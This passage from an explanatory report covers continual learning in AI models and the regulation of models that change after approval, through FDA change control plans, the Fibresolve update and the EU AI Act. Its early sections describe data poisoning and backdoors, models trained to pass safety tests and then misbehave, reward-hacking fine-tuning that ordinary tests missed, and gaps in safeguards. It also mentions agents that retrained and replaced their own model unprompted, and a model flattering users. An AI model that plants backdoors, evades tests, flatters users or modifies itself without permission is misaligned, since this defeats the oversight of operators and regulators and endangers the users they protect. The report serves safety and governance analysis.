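where n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

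The number lists pass on a habit only if the model that wrote them and the model that learns from them have the same origin. But the team found the same pattern with other data, including one example closer to a real safety problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each paired with an instruction that asked for it. The trained model gave harmful or misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the training examples were of this kind and the rest were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, so a normal test would not have detected the problem.

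These results all come from small models and data the researchers constructed, and the 15.7% effect is much weaker than the German experiment's 72%. The poisoned data also needs a distinguishing feature. When the team removed the names from the number lists, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest removing or standardising features that mark where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources, but haven't tested this.

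For a model that learns continuously, the finding undermines approving each new batch of data separately, because a batch that did no harm in a trial might do harm after next month's clean data arrive. Replaying older clean examples alongside a new batch may carry the same risk, since they could supply this kind of contrast. None of these studies tests that combination. Until someone does, it is safer to judge an update by testing the model trained on the full mixture than by inspecting the data in parts.

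### What each safeguard would miss

A **protected test set** is a set of questions that the operator keeps out of the training data. It would have revealed the loss of refusals in the Llama experiments if it had included harmful requests as well as medical and legal questions. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the test is unlikely to contain the trigger. It can also miss rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a test of 200 random requests has an 82% chance of missing the fault.

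If an operator accepts any version that keeps at least 98% of the previous version's refusals, the refusal rate could fall by a third over 20 updates even though each update passes. SafeAnchor avoids this by always comparing the refusal rate with that of the original model.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers, however thorough, can guarantee how the model will behave after one more training step. This is because two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same training.

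A tiny model with output w<sub>2</sub> × w<sub>1</sub> × x shows how. In version A both weights are 1, and in version B w<sub>1</sub> = 10 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0.1. The product of the weights is 1 in both versions, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Now both versions train for one step on an example with input 1 and right answer 0. The error is 1, and with a learning rate of 0.01 each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. In version A both weights become 0.99, and the output for this input falls only from 1 to about 0.98. In version B w<sub>2</sub> falls from 0.1 to 0, so the output becomes 0 for every input.

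Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to pass safety tests and then misbehave after a single training step on harmless data. They designed the models to fail this way, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models are as fragile, but it does mean that an operator has to repeat the safety tests after every update. That is practical for a monthly release but hardly practical for a chat service that learns from each message. Running a 200-question test after each of the 11 updates in one of Feng and colleagues' conversations would take 2,200 extra answers.

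**Limits on change** restrict which parameters an update may alter, how far they may move, or how long a change lasts. Updates to the French electricity models, for example, adjust only a few multipliers. In the conversation study, discarding the adapter after each session protected other users, but the attacker had already received the harmful answer. A limit on size helps only if dangerous changes are large, and the attacks on Qwen3-8B changed the response to one request without producing a signal that the detector could distinguish from ordinary learning. SafeAnchor's limit on direction is better targeted, but it protects only behaviour represented in its 500 examples. If they include no requests for help with fraud, for instance, nothing in the method directly preserves the model's refusal of such requests.

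**Delayed release** means training a new version but holding it back while people and programs examine it. This gives the operator time to screen all the new data together, run slow tests and notice if many examples came from one group of accounts. The delay also makes the model less current, and for learning within a chat session, even an hour's wait would remove the benefit. Waiting reveals only the problems that someone tests for. OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released the GPT-4o update, and another week with the same tests might not have changed the decision. A backdoor can go undetected for as long as nobody uses its trigger. A delay also works only if every update has to go through it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) found in controlled experiments that AI agents asked to fix faulty software sometimes retrained and replaced their own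 underlying model without being told to.

**Rollback**, which restores an earlier checkpoint, is the only one of these safeguards that can undo an unforeseen fault. But it starts only after someone notices the fault, and it cannot take back answers people have already received. It also requires a checkpoint from before the fault began, which can be hard to identify. If a model loses its refusals gradually, no single version marks the start. If the fault is a backdoor, the poisoned data may have entered months before anyone used the trigger, so the most recent version that seemed healthy may also contain the backdoor.

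Rolling back far enough to be safe loses the useful updates made since. The operator also has to find and remove the data that caused the fault, or the next round of training will reintroduce the fault. This requires a record of which data went into each version, and Clarke and colleagues' findings suggest that the cause may be a combination of batches that each looked harmless.

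## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

Most operators decide for themselves how to check an update, but a company that sells AI for diagnosing patients needs a regulator to approve the product before hospitals can use it. The regulator bases its approval on tests of one version, and each update may make those tests out of date.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This suits most hardware, but AI models are likely to need updating as patients, scanners and treatments change.

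A manufacturer can avoid new applications by never updating its model, but the approval can still go out of date as the hospital using the model changes. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

### What a change control plan contains

Since the end of 2022, US law has let FDA approve changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and submits it with the application for the device. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, and the edition FDA issued in August 2025 keeps them.

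The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the company can test. It gives how often updates are expected, from once a year or less to continuously. It also states whether every hospital gets the same update and whether a person releases each one or the software installs it automatically.

The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, what will trigger retraining (such as a set amount of new data or an observed drift), which tests a new version has to pass, and how users will learn about it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. FDA wants the new version compared with both the original device and the current version. If a change fails its tests for reasons connected with the plan, the company has to record the failure and leave the change out.

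The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then of all the changes together. The combined assessment matters because changes can interact, as poisoned and clean training data did in the backdoor experiments.

The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seize it or seek a court order. This table shows three of the invented devices FDA uses to illustrate the limits.

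| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
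| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the company retrained for the purpose it had announced but had to use a different standard for the right answer. Such plans therefore work better for input drift than for concept drift. A company can easily promise to add scans from new machines, but if doctors redefine a disease, the right answers change too, and the company may have to apply again unless its protocol covered this.

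### Fibresolve and its first update

The Californian company Imvaria makes Fibresolve, a program that checks lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. Confirming the disease can require a surgical biopsy, and Fibresolve gives specialists an additional assessment to consider before such invasive tests.

Imvaria applied for authorisation of Fibresolve in June 2022 and received it 562 days later, in January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. In the main test group of 137 patients, the device identified 55% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 18% of those without it (a specificity of 82%). The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* concludes that the device offers a "small probable benefit".

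The scans in the test data dated from 2005 to 2018, and both scanners and the guidelines for diagnosing the disease had since changed. FDA warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment and required Imvaria to carry out another study with modern scans after the device went on sale.

Imvaria later applied to add a change control plan. FDA (2025) approved three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. The device's purpose must stay the same, and each new version must perform about as well as the previous one or better, by the statistical standards of the original application.

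*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which Imvaria developed under the plan. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. Version 2 adds a second neural network that combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these three is missing, the program uses version 1.

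The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of those 83 and version 2 identified 37. False alarms fell from 29 to 26. To pass, version 2 had to be "non-inferior", which here meant the plausible range for the difference between the versions had to stay above −10 percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% range) |
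|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both ranges stay well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the test doesn't establish that version 2 is better.

The ten-point margin alone would probably have let through a version with a sensitivity about five points lower, and such losses could add up over several updates. But the team also tested whether sensitivity was significantly above a fixed threshold of 30%, which protects better against gradual decline than the margin does. At the usual 5% significance level, a version must identify at least 33 of the 83 patients to pass, one fewer than version 1 identified.

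The update did not make the device more current, however, because Imvaria trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1. It also tested both versions on the same set of old scans, so the study compares them without showing how well either works on today's scanners. Each reuse of the 300 patients also weakens the test, because a company that tries many candidate versions may keep one that happens to do well on those patients.

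The plan also keeps a weakness of the original study, since updates still have to meet that study's targets. FDA had disagreed with those targets because the study compared sensitivity and specificity with different standards, each of which favoured the device.

The permission to change the architecture looks broad, because a new architecture can amount to a new model. FDA's public summary gives no numerical limit on the size of such a change, so protection depends almost entirely on the tests.

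### What review adds to the cost of an update

FDA's database shows that the agency received the application for Fibresolve's plan on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later. This was almost two years after the original authorisation, although Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the authorisation included the plan.

Waiting for review can cost a company more than the paperwork. FDA estimates that an application takes 79 hours on average, including gathering the data. In the earlier example of a retraining schedule, the loss from an outdated model grew by 100 euros a day. If every update waited 130 days for review, the average daily cost would rise by 130 × 100 = 13,000 euros. The best schedule without review cost only 2,000 euros a day.

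With a plan, the company goes through this review once instead of before every update. It still has to pay for collecting data, testing each version, keeping records and informing users. A plan is therefore much more useful to a company that expects many similar updates than to one that expects a single large redesign.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that improvements like theirs could take years to reach patients under the earlier rules. A review of about 130 days would explain only part of that delay. The team expects to save more time by comparing versions on an existing set of patients instead of running a new clinical study for each update. This reuse of old test data is also the main weakness of the evidence for version 2.

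### Few devices have plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices they identified that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a change control plan. They call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back.

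The public records of these plans are often incomplete. About 90% list the permitted changes, but only 72% also include the protocol, the impact assessment and a way to notify users. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans, using data up to April 2026. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The companies may have given FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital can't check them.

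Neither study counts devices that update themselves without a person releasing each version. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that companies set clear boundaries for them. However, according to *AEGIS*, marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation, and even a change that a plan permits requires controlled validation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an approved plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". So far, change control plans have made it easier to release separate, tested versions but have not brought online learning into ordinary medical use.

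### The European Union's rules on learning systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. Before selling one, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned update therefore doesn't automatically require a new assessment. If a hospital model still meets every requirement after a small correction and its use stays the same, the provider can release it without one. But the provider must be able to show that compliance is unaffected, which may take much of the testing that a new assessment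 would require.

Article 43(4) explicitly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after going on sale. Such a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Like the FDA's plans, this lets a regulator or other assessor approve a range of future versions instead of a single one.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two uncertainties. The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the permitted changes, and its term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies to medical AI. A manufacturer may therefore have to judge the same update under two different tests. The paper names the FDA's change control plan as the most developed model outside the EU.

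Article 15 also requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a model might decide which patients get a scan, and only those patients receive a confirmed diagnosis. If the model retrains on these diagnoses, its training data will leave out the sick patients it wrongly passed over, and its accuracy on the scanned patients may still look excellent. One way to break the loop is to scan a small random sample of the other patients. A change control plan that covers only the training method and the pass marks would miss this problem, because the fault lies in how the model's decisions shape its data.

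European manufacturers often sell a model that stays fixed to avoid the cost of a new assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change control plans to the regulation. But these plans would cover only changes that a company can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often can't foresee what they will need. For example, a plan could include retraining on next year's scans, but probably not the response to an unknown disease.

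### When does a changing model become a new release?

A change control plan is harder to write for a general-purpose language model, because the model has no single purpose to test each version against. Developers and governments therefore rely heavily on broad tests for dangerous abilities before release. In the United States, a voluntary framework provides for government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

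A company that updated its model every five hours, the pace Cursor described for its coding model, would produce 144 versions in 30 days. If every version counted as a release, the company could no longer update that often. If only the first counted, most users would soon be working with versions the government had never examined.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what it calls model-level governance. This approach assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing used to train it, so evaluators can assess it before release. The paper argues that the approach becomes less effective as more of a system's abilities come from other sources, such as added tools or extra computing during use.

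Continual learning could weaken it further, through data poisoning or the accidental loss of safety training after the tests. The team treats this as a future problem because today's language models are largely static, but the experiments described earlier have already produced both effects in small models.

Goemans and colleagues want to keep tests before release but add measures such as monitoring after release and rules for the companies that provide the models. Monitoring suits a model that changes every day, but it detects a fault only after users have encountered it. OpenAI took about two days to recognise that a version of GPT-4o was flattering users. A similar delay may be acceptable for flattery, but not for a model that has begun to help people make weapons.

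A rule for frequent updates also has to define when an updated model counts as a new one. The strictest definition counts any change in the weights as a new model. This is easy to apply but would treat a trivial correction like a complete redesign. A definition based on version names would be just as easy to apply, but a company could avoid review by keeping the old name.

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025), a philosopher at the University of Zürich, argues that retraining is part of the nature of an AI system, so a system can remain the same one when its weights change. Under this definition, it remains the same if it performs the same technical function, has to meet the same criteria of trustworthiness and meets them to a compatible degree. The FDA's plans similarly fix the purpose and the required performance while allowing the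 weights to change.

The hard part is deciding what "compatible" means. If the regulator compared each version only with the one before, a model could change completely without ever counting as new, as with the slowly falling refusal rates in the previous section. The regulator therefore has to compare each version with the last one that an outside evaluator tested.

Even a fixed comparison covers only the abilities that someone measures. A limit on the time between full evaluations would help with the rest. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for the US Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that confidence in a system should depend on continued checks, with new tests at regular intervals or after particular events. Under this approach, an approval would lapse if the operator stopped testing, even if the weights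 had not changed. The approach also covers the fixed model in a changing hospital, which rules about modifications miss.

For a model that changes several times a day, an outside evaluator could approve the company's release process and test some of the versions. The company would run the same automated safety tests on every version, keep each checkpoint and its data records, and stop releases if a result crossed a fixed limit. The evaluator would repeat slower tests every month or after a large change. This is less thorough than examining every version, and it works only if the evaluator can inspect the company's records and choose which checkpoints to test.

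### Harm from waiting and harm from a wide permission

Review can cause harm when it delays a correction. Suppose new scanner software makes a diagnostic model miss two more cancers a day across all the hospitals that use the model. If the repaired version waits 130 days for approval, doctors who rely on the model could miss 260 cancers that the repaired version would have caught. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, warns that without well-designed change control plans, review could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from patients.

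Too broad a permission shifts the risk to the patients who use the next version. A company may retrain its model for a good reason and make it worse for a small group that hardly appears in the test data, and no regulator checks for this before the release. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, for example, compared the two versions of Fibresolve in many subgroups but caution that none of the differences is reliable.

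In its guidance, the FDA asks whether a plan includes criteria for rolling back a faulty update. But if the scanners or the disease have changed, the previous version will probably fail too. Hospitals then have to manage without the model until the company has tested a new one. The wait is shorter if the plan already covers the repair.
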